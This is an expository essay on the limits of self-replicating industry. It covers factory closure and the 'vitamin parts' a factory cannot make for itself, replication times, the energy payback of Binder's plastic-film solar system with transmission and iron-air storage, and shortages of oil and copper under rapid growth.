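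Lackner and Wendt's auxons would be 10 to 30 cm in size and run on a grid of ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up desert soil and carry it to electric ovens, which would separate out the ten most common elements at up to 2,300 °C. Others would shape the products into machine parts and solar panels. Using only common elements would speed up growth, because the colony would process little more soil than ends up in its machines.

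Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen could easily leak from the ovens at such temperatures. Freitas and Merkle added that it might explode in the Earth's air. They also pointed out that the proposal does not specify which elements the robots, heat sensors or chip-making plant would contain. The doubling time of three to six months is therefore a target for a colony whose most difficult components have not yet been designed.

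Metzger and colleagues planned a lunar industry that would require launching as little as possible from Earth. Machines from Earth would first build a cruder generation weighing 2.5 times as much, because the early lunar refineries would produce only poor alloys. People on Earth would control the robots at first. Later generations would make better materials, then circuit boards and finally chips. Landing 41 tonnes over the whole programme could lead to 40,000 tonnes of machinery, while a slower version would land 12 tonnes and end with 156 tonnes. Either would take roughly two decades or less. They call the assessment very rough. They specify only the first generation's machines and extrapolate the rest, so they are assuming that the later industry can make chips.

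Borgue and Hein's probe would copy only part of itself, which is an easier task. It would make 47 kg of each copy, mostly mining and printing equipment, and add 23 kg of electronics, solar cells and other parts brought from Earth. An ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh only 25 kg, so each copy saves very little launch mass. They estimate that the replicating probe becomes cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after about 17 copies, or after four if it could make 90% of itself.

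### The closure problem

Earlier studies of space manufacturing, which NASA cites, estimated that a factory could make 90% to 96% of its own parts by mass, a share known as closure. Engineers sometimes call the parts it can't make "vitamin parts". They include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 96 tonnes of each copy and imports the other four. The imports grow as fast as the factories do:

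| Doublings | Factories | Imports for the latest doubling | Total imports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| 5 | 32 | 64 tonnes | 124 tonnes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 2.1 million tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 2.1 billion tonnes | 4.3 billion tonnes |

The thirtieth doubling alone would take more chips, bearings and instruments by weight than all the steel the world now makes in a year.

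If outside suppliers can deliver only 400 tonnes a year, growth stops being exponential much sooner. With yearly doubling, there are 128 factories after seven years. From then on, the imports are enough for only 100 new factories a year, so there are 1,428 factories after twenty years instead of a million. Raising closure from 96% to 99% would let the same imports equip four times as many factories, but this would allow only two more doublings before imports limited growth.

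Metzger and colleagues found the same problem in their model. Electronics make up about 390 kg, or 5%, of their first 7.7-tonne set. At that share, 40,000 tonnes of machinery would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, about fifty times the mass they plan to land on the Moon. They therefore concluded that the lunar industry would have to make its own chips within a few decades.

A factory can make 96% of its own mass but a much smaller share of its part types. Beams, casings and tracks account for most of the mass, and a few processes can make them all. Chips, lenses and sensors weigh little, but each needs its own materials and machines. In the design by Metzger and colleagues, the third generation builds 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the first set, to put up the dust-free laboratories needed to make chips.

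Those new machines have parts of their own, which may call for still more machines. Suppose the factory starts with N part types, and making each type adds an average of q new types to the list. If the new types add others at the same rate, the full list has

N + N × q + N × q² + … = N ÷ (1 − q)

part types. With 1,000 types at the start, q = 0.5 gives a final list of 2,000 and q = 0.9 gives 10,000. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA team argued that it must end somewhere, because existing industry already makes all the machines it uses. But existing industry is vast, and Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

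Rare elements cause a similar difficulty. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new machinery. For any one element, this extraction ratio is

R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1% of the machinery and the factory extracted 93% of it, each kilogram of machinery would require about 750 kg of soil. The same mass of aluminium, which makes up almost 7% of the soil, would require only 0.16 kg. The lunar factory therefore uses aluminium wire, with spun basalt as insulation.

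The team's own design needs 18 elements and would have to dig up 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory it builds. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would have to dig up almost 3,000 kg. Either could get more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. The remaining materials account for nearly all the digging, so the team suggested that importing the last 5% to 10% might be cheaper.

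A closed factory must also make enough of every part, and quickly enough. If it needs two years to make the bearings for one copy, it cannot copy itself every year, however fast it makes everything else.

Closure also includes information, because something has to control all this work. In 2020 Borgue and Hein named immature AI as one of the main obstacles to a fully self-replicating probe. A superintelligence would by definition remove that obstacle, but it would need chips to run on, which are among the hardest parts for a small factory to make.

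### How long one copy takes

A factory has made its own mass in parts when its total output equals its mass. The simplest estimate of the replication time is therefore

replication time = mass of the factory ÷ useful output per day

The first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues describe weighs 7,700 kg. Its eight 3D printers each make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, and they have enough sunlight to work 70% of the time. Together they make about 67 kg a day (4 kg an hour × 24 hours × 0.7), so the set makes its own mass in about 115 days. A cruder copy that weighs 2.5 times as much takes about nine and a half months.

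The printing speed was optimistic, since commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, according to Metzger and colleagues. At 0.1 kg an hour, the set would need 19 months to make its own mass and almost four years to make the cruder copy. Metzger and colleagues suggested printing moulds and casting the parts in metal, which they thought would easily raise output to 1 kg an hour per machine. The set could then make its own mass in 57 days.

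Each printer added to a self-copying factory shortens the replication time by less than the one before, because the factory must copy that printer too. If the factory is nearly all printers, the replication time is the mass of one printer divided by its output rate. Metzger and colleagues put this at about three months for a 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time, but those figures give about six months.

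Faulty parts lengthen the replication time further. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates it for the same set of machines, assuming that only 80% of the parts pass inspection. Yearly output falls from 24.5 tonnes to 19.6, which raises the replication time from 115 days to 143.

The 115 days are shorter than the one-year doubling time that Binder calculates for a whole economy, but the set contains no chip plant, and the formula leaves out the time robots need to assemble the parts. The formula gives exactly one year for the NASA factory only because the team sized the machinery to make 100 tonnes a year.

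Freitas and Merkle suggest that the time a replicator takes to copy itself generally grows in proportion to the fourth root of its mass. The designs they compare fit this rule only loosely. An interstellar probe that Freitas designed in 1980 weighs 443 tonnes, 4.4 times as much as the lunar factory, so by this rule it should take about 1.5 times as long to copy itself. Its design gives a time of 54 years, compared with one year for the factory. Both times come from paper designs, so they are weak evidence for any general law.

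### Wear, repair and limited lifetimes

Machines that break down or wear out need replacing, and their replacements add nothing to the total stock. Freitas and Merkle express this as a birth rate minus a death rate. If the stock makes new machines at a rate r, as a fraction of itself per year, and machines break down at random after an average life of L years, then the growth rate is

g = r − 1 ÷ L

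Machines that all last exactly L years have a smaller effect, because most machines in a fast-growing stock are young and have not yet reached that age. The growth rate then satisfies

g = r × (1 − e^(−g × L))

The table uses a stock of machines that makes its own mass in new machines every year (r = 1) and puts each new machine to work at once.

| Average life | Doubling time with random breakdowns | Doubling time if all wear out at the same age |
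|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 years | 10.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 2 years | 16.6 months | 10.4 months |
| 1 year | No growth | No growth |

A machine must last long enough to make more than its own mass, or the stock of machines cannot grow. Lackner and Wendt assumed that their self-reproducing machines, called auxons, would last for several growth cycles. Binder's suggestion of cheaper, less durable equipment works only if the equipment survives for several doublings. Random breakdowns are a greater danger than wear because they destroy new machines as readily as old ones.

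Repair makes machines last longer, but spare parts use up output that could have gone into copies, and a machine under repair produces nothing. The NASA team set aside four tonnes of its seed for mobile robots that would do assembly and repairs. Metzger and colleagues assumed, more cautiously, that most machines are retired once they have built the next generation, which leaves a margin for breakdowns that the robots cannot fix.

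### What people have built

The NASA team proposed four stages for developing a replicator, which are a useful way to judge what exists:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then does the same.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** it receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and must make every part itself.
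- **Phase D:** it starts from ores and soil.

Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, the engineers who worked out this plan, outlined a 20-year development programme in *Self-replicating systems* (1980).

In a 2020 review, Borgue and Hein found no hardware that made all its own parts from raw materials. The machines they reviewed only assembled prefabricated parts. In the 1950s, the British scientist Lionel Penrose made simple blocks that linked up into copies of an existing pair when he shook them. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University built robots from a few identical motorised cubes. Such a robot could stack more cubes into a copy of itself within minutes, but people supplied the cubes, and ordinary factories had already done the slow work of making their motors and electronics.

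In 2005 the engineer Adrian Bowyer started the RepRap project, whose desktop 3D printers can print many of the plastic parts for another printer like themselves. People still supply the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the copy.

Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese plant, then about to open, where robots would build other robots with only 100 people supervising. Automation on that scale removes most of the labour from assembly, but such a factory would still depend on outside suppliers for materials and equipment.

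The online essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a device that could come closer to Phase C. It is a 50 kg box, about a metre on each side, full of robot arms and machine tools. The design shrinks a 6,250 kg machine shop to a fifth of its length, width and height and replaces the machinist with a robot. A commenter on the essay argued that the main obstacle was the lack of AI that could do a machinist's routine work, such as changing cutting tools and clearing tangled metal shavings. With such AI, a small machine shop might make most of its own metal parts, but it would still need computer chips from elsewhere.

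## How quickly an energy supply can pay for its own construction

The lunar, desert and asteroid factories described above would all run on solar power. A factory that copies itself has to copy its solar panels too, using energy from the panels it already has. A whole economy likewise has to build new power stations with energy from its existing ones. If a panel takes a year to produce the energy used to make it, nothing that depends on such panels can double in a week.

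### Why payback time limits growth

The energy payback time of an energy system is the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. One megajoule runs a one-kilowatt heater for about 17 minutes.

Call the payback time τ, in days. Adding 1 MJ a day of output costs τ MJ, so an economy that produces P MJ a day can add at most P ÷ τ to its daily output each day. Its growth rate therefore cannot exceed

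g = 1 ÷ τ

and its doubling time cannot be shorter than 0.69 τ. With a ten-day payback, the panels can double every 6.9 days at best. Doubling takes less time than payback because new panels start supplying energy for further panels at once. The limit assumes that all the energy goes into building more capacity. If half of it went to other uses, doubling would take twice as long.

A reader of Forethought's research note used this limit to argue against very fast growth. They cited a meta-analysis that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years, depending on the type, and a study that found about half a year for a wind turbine in north-eastern Brazil. They concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. That minimum is slightly too high, since a one-year payback time allows doubling in just over eight months. But the reader also pointed out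 that neither figure includes storage, which aluminium smelters and chip plants need because they cannot tolerate long shutdowns.

Published payback times also depend on how researchers count energy. Most life-cycle studies count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. A station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity burns 2.5 MJ of fuel for each megajoule it delivers, so each megajoule from the panel counts as 2.5 MJ. The studies convert the electricity used in manufacturing the same way, so the conversion would not affect the payback time if manufacturing used only electricity. But panel makers also burn fuel directly for heat, so the usual method gives a shorter payback time than an economy running only on solar electricity would have. Binder prefers to count the electricity itself, and puts the payback time of present energy sources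 at around one year.

### The slowest industry

The payback times given earlier for steel, computing and other industries assumed present energy sources. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives payback times for a fully automated American economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from present-day solar farms.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
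|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Even with fossil fuels, energy is the slowest industry, though only by a small margin. The margin is much larger with solar electricity because a solar farm, though it needs no fuel, needs far more equipment for each watt it delivers. A payback time of 19 months limits the economy's growth rate to 0.64 per year. The actual maximum is lower, at 0.48 per year, so the economy doubles in about 17 months, compared with seven months when it burns fossil fuels. Binder's article, which assumes that more of today's production methods remain in use, puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

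These figures are for panels designed to last for decades. Another reader of Forethought's note argued that no physical law prevents a panel from generating the energy used to make it within a day or two, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double that quickly. The reader who had raised the objection mostly agreed, but added that panels could not become much more efficient, so any large gain would have to come from using less energy to make each one.

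Binder's design turns 25% of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical ceiling for a cell with two light-absorbing layers is about 46%. Higher efficiency could therefore shorten the payback time by less than a factor of two.

### How much energy materials need

The energy used to make a panel's materials is the sum of each material's mass multiplied by its embodied energy, which is the energy spent to make a kilogram of it from raw resources. The Gibbs floor is the least energy that thermodynamics allows any process to use to make the same material from its natural sources.

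Iron is a simple example. Its main ore, haematite, consists of iron and oxygen, and separating them takes at least 742 kilojoules for each 112 grams of iron, or 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. The table compares the minimum energy for some materials in Binder's design with their present embodied energy, in megajoules per kilogram.

| Material | Embodied energy today | Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
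| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

Steel and aluminium production is closer to the minimum possible energy use than the standard figures suggest, because those figures count electricity as the fuel burned to generate it. The world's best plants use about twice the minimum energy for iron and aluminium, and that ratio has barely changed despite decades of work by engineers with a strong incentive to cut energy bills. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires extra equipment, such as more stages for recovering waste heat. Making that equipment also takes energy, so adding it is a poor choice for an economy trying to grow quickly.

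The theoretical minimum energy needed to produce copper is below zero because its usual ores contain sulphur. Turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes, so in principle a copper smelter could be a power source. In practice, miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, and crushing takes far more energy than the chemistry. Better chemistry would do little to reduce the energy needed for crushing.

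A large gap between the energy a process uses and the theoretical minimum does not guarantee an easy improvement. Titanium producers still use an old, very energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed. A superintelligence might find a replacement, but it could cut the energy needed to make steel by a factor of about two at most. There is much more room to reduce the mass of material in each solar panel.

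### A solar panel made of plastic film

A conventional panel weighs roughly 10 kg per square metre, and most of that mass keeps it working outdoors for 25 years or more. If the number of panels doubles every few weeks, such durability is wasted, since nearly all the panels are new. Binder therefore designed every part of his system to last one year, using the least material that would work.

His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over fields, that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. A machine would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. The film has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the infrared that passes through. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99% of the light it can use.

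One square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make. Almost half of that goes into the plastic sheets, and another 30% into thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep water away from the perovskite. The perovskite accounts for only 7%.

In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A one-square-metre panel with 25% efficiency, losing a further fifth to dust, heat and wiring, delivers an average of 40 watts. It would take about 28 hours to produce 4.1 MJ, the energy needed to make the panel on its own.

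Copper cables collect the electricity from each hectare of panels and carry it to a converter that raises the voltage. Together, the cables and converter add 44 grams and almost 2 MJ per square metre of panel. Converters today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy growing this fast. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead and accepts an iron core 2.7 times as heavy. With cables and converters included, the payback time is 1.7 days.

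### Distance and darkness

Few factories could run on power that is available only beside the solar panels and only in daylight. Binder's main case includes 1,000 km of transmission and enough storage for the night.

The line consists of bare aluminium conductors on steel towers. A higher voltage needs less aluminium to carry the same power, but needs taller and heavier towers. The line takes the least energy to build at around 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. For each kilowatt it carries, 1,000 km of line weighs 16 kg and takes 440 MJ to make. The panels that supply an average of one kilowatt weigh only 2.5 kg and take about 100 MJ to make.

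Energy storage takes a lot of energy to build because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of matter can hold, and also largely determines how much energy it takes to make the material. Making a battery therefore usually takes much more energy than the battery can store at one time. Binder's design avoids this problem by storing energy in iron ore, which needs almost no processing.

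Charging an iron-air battery turns iron oxide into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. Building the battery takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule it can deliver. The first charge takes the largest share of that energy, because the ore is more oxidised than the rust that forms in later cycles. Each iron atom needs three electrons the first time and two from then on, and the battery never returns the energy of the extra electron. The battery also loses about 45% of the energy in every cycle, so a solar field with storage needs about a third more panels. Lithium-ion batteries lose only 10% to 15%, but Binder estimates that they and similar sealed batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

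The table gives the payback time of the complete system in days.

| Distance | No storage, present processes | With storage, present processes | No storage, Gibbs floor | With storage, Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 15.3 | 9.9 |

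Distance matters more than anything else in the design. In the main case, building the system takes 900 MJ for each kilowatt it delivers: 572 MJ for cables, converters and the long line, 174 MJ for storage and 154 MJ for panels. A kilowatt supplies 86.4 MJ a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. Even if every material could be made with the minimum energy thermodynamics allows (its Gibbs floor), the payback time would fall only to 3.4 days.

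Storing solar power before transmitting it lengthens the payback time over short distances but shortens it over long ones. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and its current peaks at noon, and the energy lost as heat rises with the square of the current. If the current follows half a sine wave during the day, the average of its square is π²/4 times the square of its average. The line then needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as it would with a steady current to keep losses the same. Beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 km, the batteries take less energy to make than the extra aluminium.

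Binder's storage would hold about 12 hours of average output. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had objected that four hours of battery storage was "not nearly enough" for reliable solar power. Twelve hours covers the night but not a cloudy week, so factories would have to slow down in bad weather, draw power from solar fields in other regions or have larger batteries. Doubling the storage would add two days to the payback time, while a second 1,000 km power line would add at least five.

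### Time lost before the first watt

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double every 7.2 days if each megajoule went to work the moment someone spent it. In reality, smelters and factories use the energy days or weeks before the finished system delivers any. For an average lag of L days, the growth rate satisfies the same kind of equation as any other delayed investment:

g = (1 ÷ τ) × e^(−g × L)

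Binder estimated how long each step takes if robots do the work, all the plants are side by side and nothing waits in a warehouse. Most steps take a few hours. Purifying copper and nickel takes about a week, because a stronger current would make the metal grow in spikes instead of smooth plates. But this step involves only about 4% of the energy, so it has little effect on the average time.

Installation matters more. Robots take about a day and a half to put up a section of overhead line and about two days to install and charge a battery. A field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. About two-thirds of the energy is delayed only by these last one or two days.

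The average lag of 2.4 days reduces the growth rate from 0.096 to 0.080 per day and lengthens the doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7. Lags slow faster designs proportionally more. For panels beside the factory without storage, an average lag of 1.8 days nearly doubles the doubling time, from 1.2 days to 2.3.

### The energy in the factories

So far the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, film plants and tower workshops. That is reasonable when a plant runs for 30 years, because this energy is spread over decades of output. But in an economy that doubles every two weeks, most plants have been running for less than three weeks, so the energy used to build them is spread over very little output.

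Suppose a plant took K megajoules to build and makes n units a day. If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, the number of plants has to grow at the same rate, which costs λ × K megajoules a day for each existing plant. If the direct energy of each unit is ε, the full energy is

ε + λ × K ÷ n = ε × (1 + λ × b)

where b = K ÷ (n × ε). Binder calls b the breakeven time. It is how long the plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it.

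One example is Binder's aluminium smelting cell, a steel shell on a concrete pad with carbon blocks in a bath of molten salt. It needs to last only a year and takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. In that year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium with an embodied energy of about 62 million MJ, so its breakeven time is 2.6 ÷ 62 of a year, or about 16 days.

The solar power system needs 36 such processes. The capital term is the sum of each process's share of the direct payback time multiplied by its breakeven time, which comes to 154 days squared.

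| Process | Direct payback (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Capital term (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Making the battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 8 |
| The other 31 processes | 6.5 | – | 46 |
| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

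Silicon switches account for about 1% of the direct energy but 11% of the capital term, because chip plants take so much energy to build relative to their output.

The full payback time is now 10.4 + 154λ, and the growth rate is one divided by that. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day

The factories add about eight days to the payback time, bringing it to almost 19 days. At that rate, the system doubles every 13 days.

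The plants also take time to build. Binder again used Claude for the estimates, which allow a day or two for making a plant's materials and one to two weeks for construction. Furnaces need another week or two because workers have to heat the brick lining slowly to keep it from cracking. Most plants would be ready in two to three weeks, and the hottest ones in up to five. With these lags and the earlier ones included, the doubling time is 16 days.

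The next table shows the doubling time for each of Binder's four designs, in days, as he adds the corrections.

| Design | Direct energy only | With factories | With factories and lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0 km, with storage | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

The simplest design loses most of its advantage once the energy used to build its factories is included. Its panels could double in just over a day, but without storage its factories work only in daylight, so it needs more of them. Making the panels even lighter would hardly help. When the capital term dominates, the growth rate is close to one divided by the square root of that term, so doubling the growth rate would require cutting the factories' embodied energy to a quarter.

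In the main design, too, the factories limit the gains from better chemistry. If the direct payback time fell from 10.4 days to 3.4 while the factories stayed the same, the doubling time given by the quadratic would fall only from 13 days to 10.

All these figures assume that the plants are next to one another. Moving materials between distant plants would take little energy. Binder allows 0.3 MJ for carrying a kilogram 1,000 km, about the same as rail freight, whereas making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ. Delays are more serious, because materials spend time at each stage being loaded, transported and stored. Binder expects AI to reduce most of these delays to less than a day. Even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain, he finds all four designs double in about ten days to a month.

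### Parts and plants that no one has tested

Nobody has built this system, and some of its parts have never worked for close to a year. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but no manufacturer produces them at scale. Researchers have run the battery's iron-based catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

Short lifetimes matter less here than they would for an ordinary solar farm. At a doubling time of 16 days, almost 99% of the panels would be less than 100 days old, so a design that failed after 100 days would slow growth very little. The same applies to the battery, since 500 hours of discharge at 12 hours a night would last six weeks, or between two and three doublings. A simpler catalyst would reduce the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

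Weather could be a greater danger, since a storm destroys new panels along with old ones. The reader who raised the payback objection with Forethought thought engineers could probably cut the embodied energy of panels significantly, but only until the panels became too fragile to survive windstorms on Earth. Binder relies on 11 grams of steel staples per square metre to hold the film down. Thicker plastic would add little to the payback time, though. Doubling all the energy in the panels would raise the direct payback time only from 10.4 days to 12.2, because the power line accounts for so much of the total.

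The factory estimates are weaker. Binder had Claude work out the lightest plant that could carry out each process and last a year, then checked the results against input-output data for similar American industries. Most of the plants contain less embodied energy, relative to what they process, than their real counterparts, by a factor of up to six, and two contain more. The largest gap is in trucking, where the design's breakeven time is 19 times shorter, mainly because its vehicles run day and night.

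Replacing the designed factories with the capital that American industry uses raises the doubling time from 13 days to 32, before counting any lags, so the basic result does not depend on an AI model's estimates of factory size. But the comparison is rough because it relies on the same broad industry averages that may understate the equipment in chip plants.

The construction times are harder to defend. Two to three weeks is far shorter than the three to six months that Binder allows robot crews elsewhere in the series, although many of these plants are simpler than a car factory. If builders spend a plant's energy evenly over a construction time T, growth multiplies its effective cost by

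(e^(λ × T) − 1) ÷ (λ × T)

The main design would double in about 24 days instead of 16 if every plant took three months to build, and in about 33 days if every plant took six. With three-month construction and factories as energy-intensive as today's, doubling would take between six and seven weeks. Slower construction and more energy-intensive factories could make growth several times slower than Binder's central figure, but still much faster than the 17-month doubling time that present solar farms allow.

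These results are all upper limits. Binder proves that leaving industries out of the calculation can only raise the calculated maximum growth rate. His system includes the energy to build its installation robots and silicon switches, but not the long supply chains for robots, vehicles and computer chips, which he accepts could limit growth more than energy does. It also ignores any shortage of caesium, iodine or copper.

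### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

Binder estimates that solar power, fossil fuels and nuclear power could all have payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits. He excludes wind and hydroelectric power because there is too little of either to supply a much larger economy.

Fossil fuels would be the easiest choice at first, since the equipment already exists. Binder's article estimates that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but climate damage would limit their use before supplies ran short. That limit is partly a choice, so a government in an arms race or a superintelligence indifferent to the climate might ignore it for several doublings.

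He objects to nuclear fission because reactors are large and slow to build. He expects fusion plants to be worse in this respect and considers the technology speculative. A reader of Forethought's note disagreed, expecting fusion to do better than solar power and to be reasonably likely to work if there were many extremely superhuman AIs. The reader who had raised the payback objection agreed that one of those AIs would probably find a kind of fusion with a short payback time.

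A short payback time would not be enough, however. If builders commit the energy for a plant evenly over a construction time T, and everything else is free, the maximum growth rate is

g = ln(1 + T ÷ τ) ÷ T

For a fusion plant that takes a year to build and recovers the energy used to build it in five days, this gives a doubling time of 59 days. Cutting the energy recovery time to one day would reduce the doubling time only to 43 days. To match the 16-day doubling time of Binder's solar design, a plant that recovers its energy in five days would have to be built in about two months. Fusion could overtake solar power if a superintelligence found a reactor design small enough to mass-produce in a factory.

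## Raw materials and the speed of spreading

In Binder's model, industry in the solar system doubles in about 16 days only if its builders never run short of caesium, iodine or copper. Energy limits the speed of growth as long as every factory can get its materials. Materials can become the limit when an element becomes scarce or the nearest fresh supply is too far away.

### Costlier mining

Miners usually dig the richest and shallowest deposits first, so a fast-growing economy has to move on to poorer ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the effect by assuming that mines need 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as much capital for the same output. Without this increase, the automated American economy grows at 0.79 per year with plants staffed around the clock. The table gives the growth rate per year when one kind of mining needs more capital.

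| Costlier sector | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | Doubling time at 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 36 months |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 12 months |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 11 months |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 13 months |
| Other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 13 months |
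| All together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 50 months |

Metals barely affect the speed of spreading because metal mines hold little of the economy's capital. Poorer ore also raises the cost of mining and concentrating a metal but not the cost of smelting it, because mines turn their ore into a concentrate of standard quality.

Binder assumes that halving the metal content of the ore doubles the cost of mining it, because the mine has to process twice as much rock. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. He estimates that an economy ten times the present size would be mining ore with 0.15% copper, at 3.3 times the present capital cost, compared with only 1.4 times for iron. He expects costlier metals to reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, which would lengthen the doubling time by about eight days.

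A few minor metals are harder to supply. Dysprosium, which helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. Getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its mass in other elements and throwing most of them away.

### Oil and the switch to electricity

Oil matters much more than metals because oil and gas wells account for more capital than any kind of mine, and because people burn most of the oil they extract. Binder estimates that the world has used about 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover another 1.5 trillion. Roughly a third of the oil used so far went into building the capital that exists today.

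Doubling that capital would take another 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels of oil, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn during the build-up. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels, far more than remains, so oil would run short after little more than one doubling. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer.

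This is really an energy shortage, so electricity can relieve it. Binder recalculated growth with electricity in place of all fossil fuels, assuming that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. Each row of the table is for a grid with a single power source, and the columns use projected equipment costs for different years.

| Source | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
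|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 12 months |
| Solar with 4-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18 months |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 17 months |

Fossil fuels would still allow growth of 0.58 per year even if oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract. An economy optimized only for speed would therefore keep burning them well past that point before switching to solar power with batteries.

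Binder's main estimate doubles mining costs to allow for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, which leaves growth at 0.70 per year. But none of the electric grids in the table reaches that rate at 2030 costs, and solar with batteries falls far below it. A doubling time of about a year therefore depends on continued use of fossil fuels or on solar equipment that takes much less capital to build.

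### How much is in the ground

Whether an element will run out depends on whether one counts its reserves, its resources or all of it in the Earth's crust. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that people can profitably extract now or might be able to extract later. Reserves are the part that could be extracted profitably at the time of the estimate. Crustal abundance is an element's average share of all the rock in the crust, most of which is not ore. Caesium, for example, is slightly more abundant in the crust than tin, but tin reserves are about thirty times as large.

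Reserves are a poor guide to how much of a mineral can ultimately be mined. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, yet reserves had risen to 980 million tonnes by 2024. Meinert, Robinson and Nassar (2016), in *Mineral Resources*, explain that most companies survey only 20 to 30 years' worth of ore in advance. They compare forecasts based on reserves to predicting when a household will run out of food by looking in its refrigerator.

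Even the larger stocks would not last long if industry doubled quickly. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Copper* that known deposits hold 1.5 billion tonnes of copper and undiscovered ones an estimated 3.5 billion. Meinert and colleagues expected supplies of this size to last at least until the end of the century. They also cite a model estimate of 89 billion tonnes within mineable depth, enough for millennia.

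Those forecasts assume that demand grows slowly. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. If so, the 5 billion tonnes would run out during the third doubling and the 89 billion during the seventh. If capital doubled every year, the 89 billion tonnes would last less than seven years instead of millennia.

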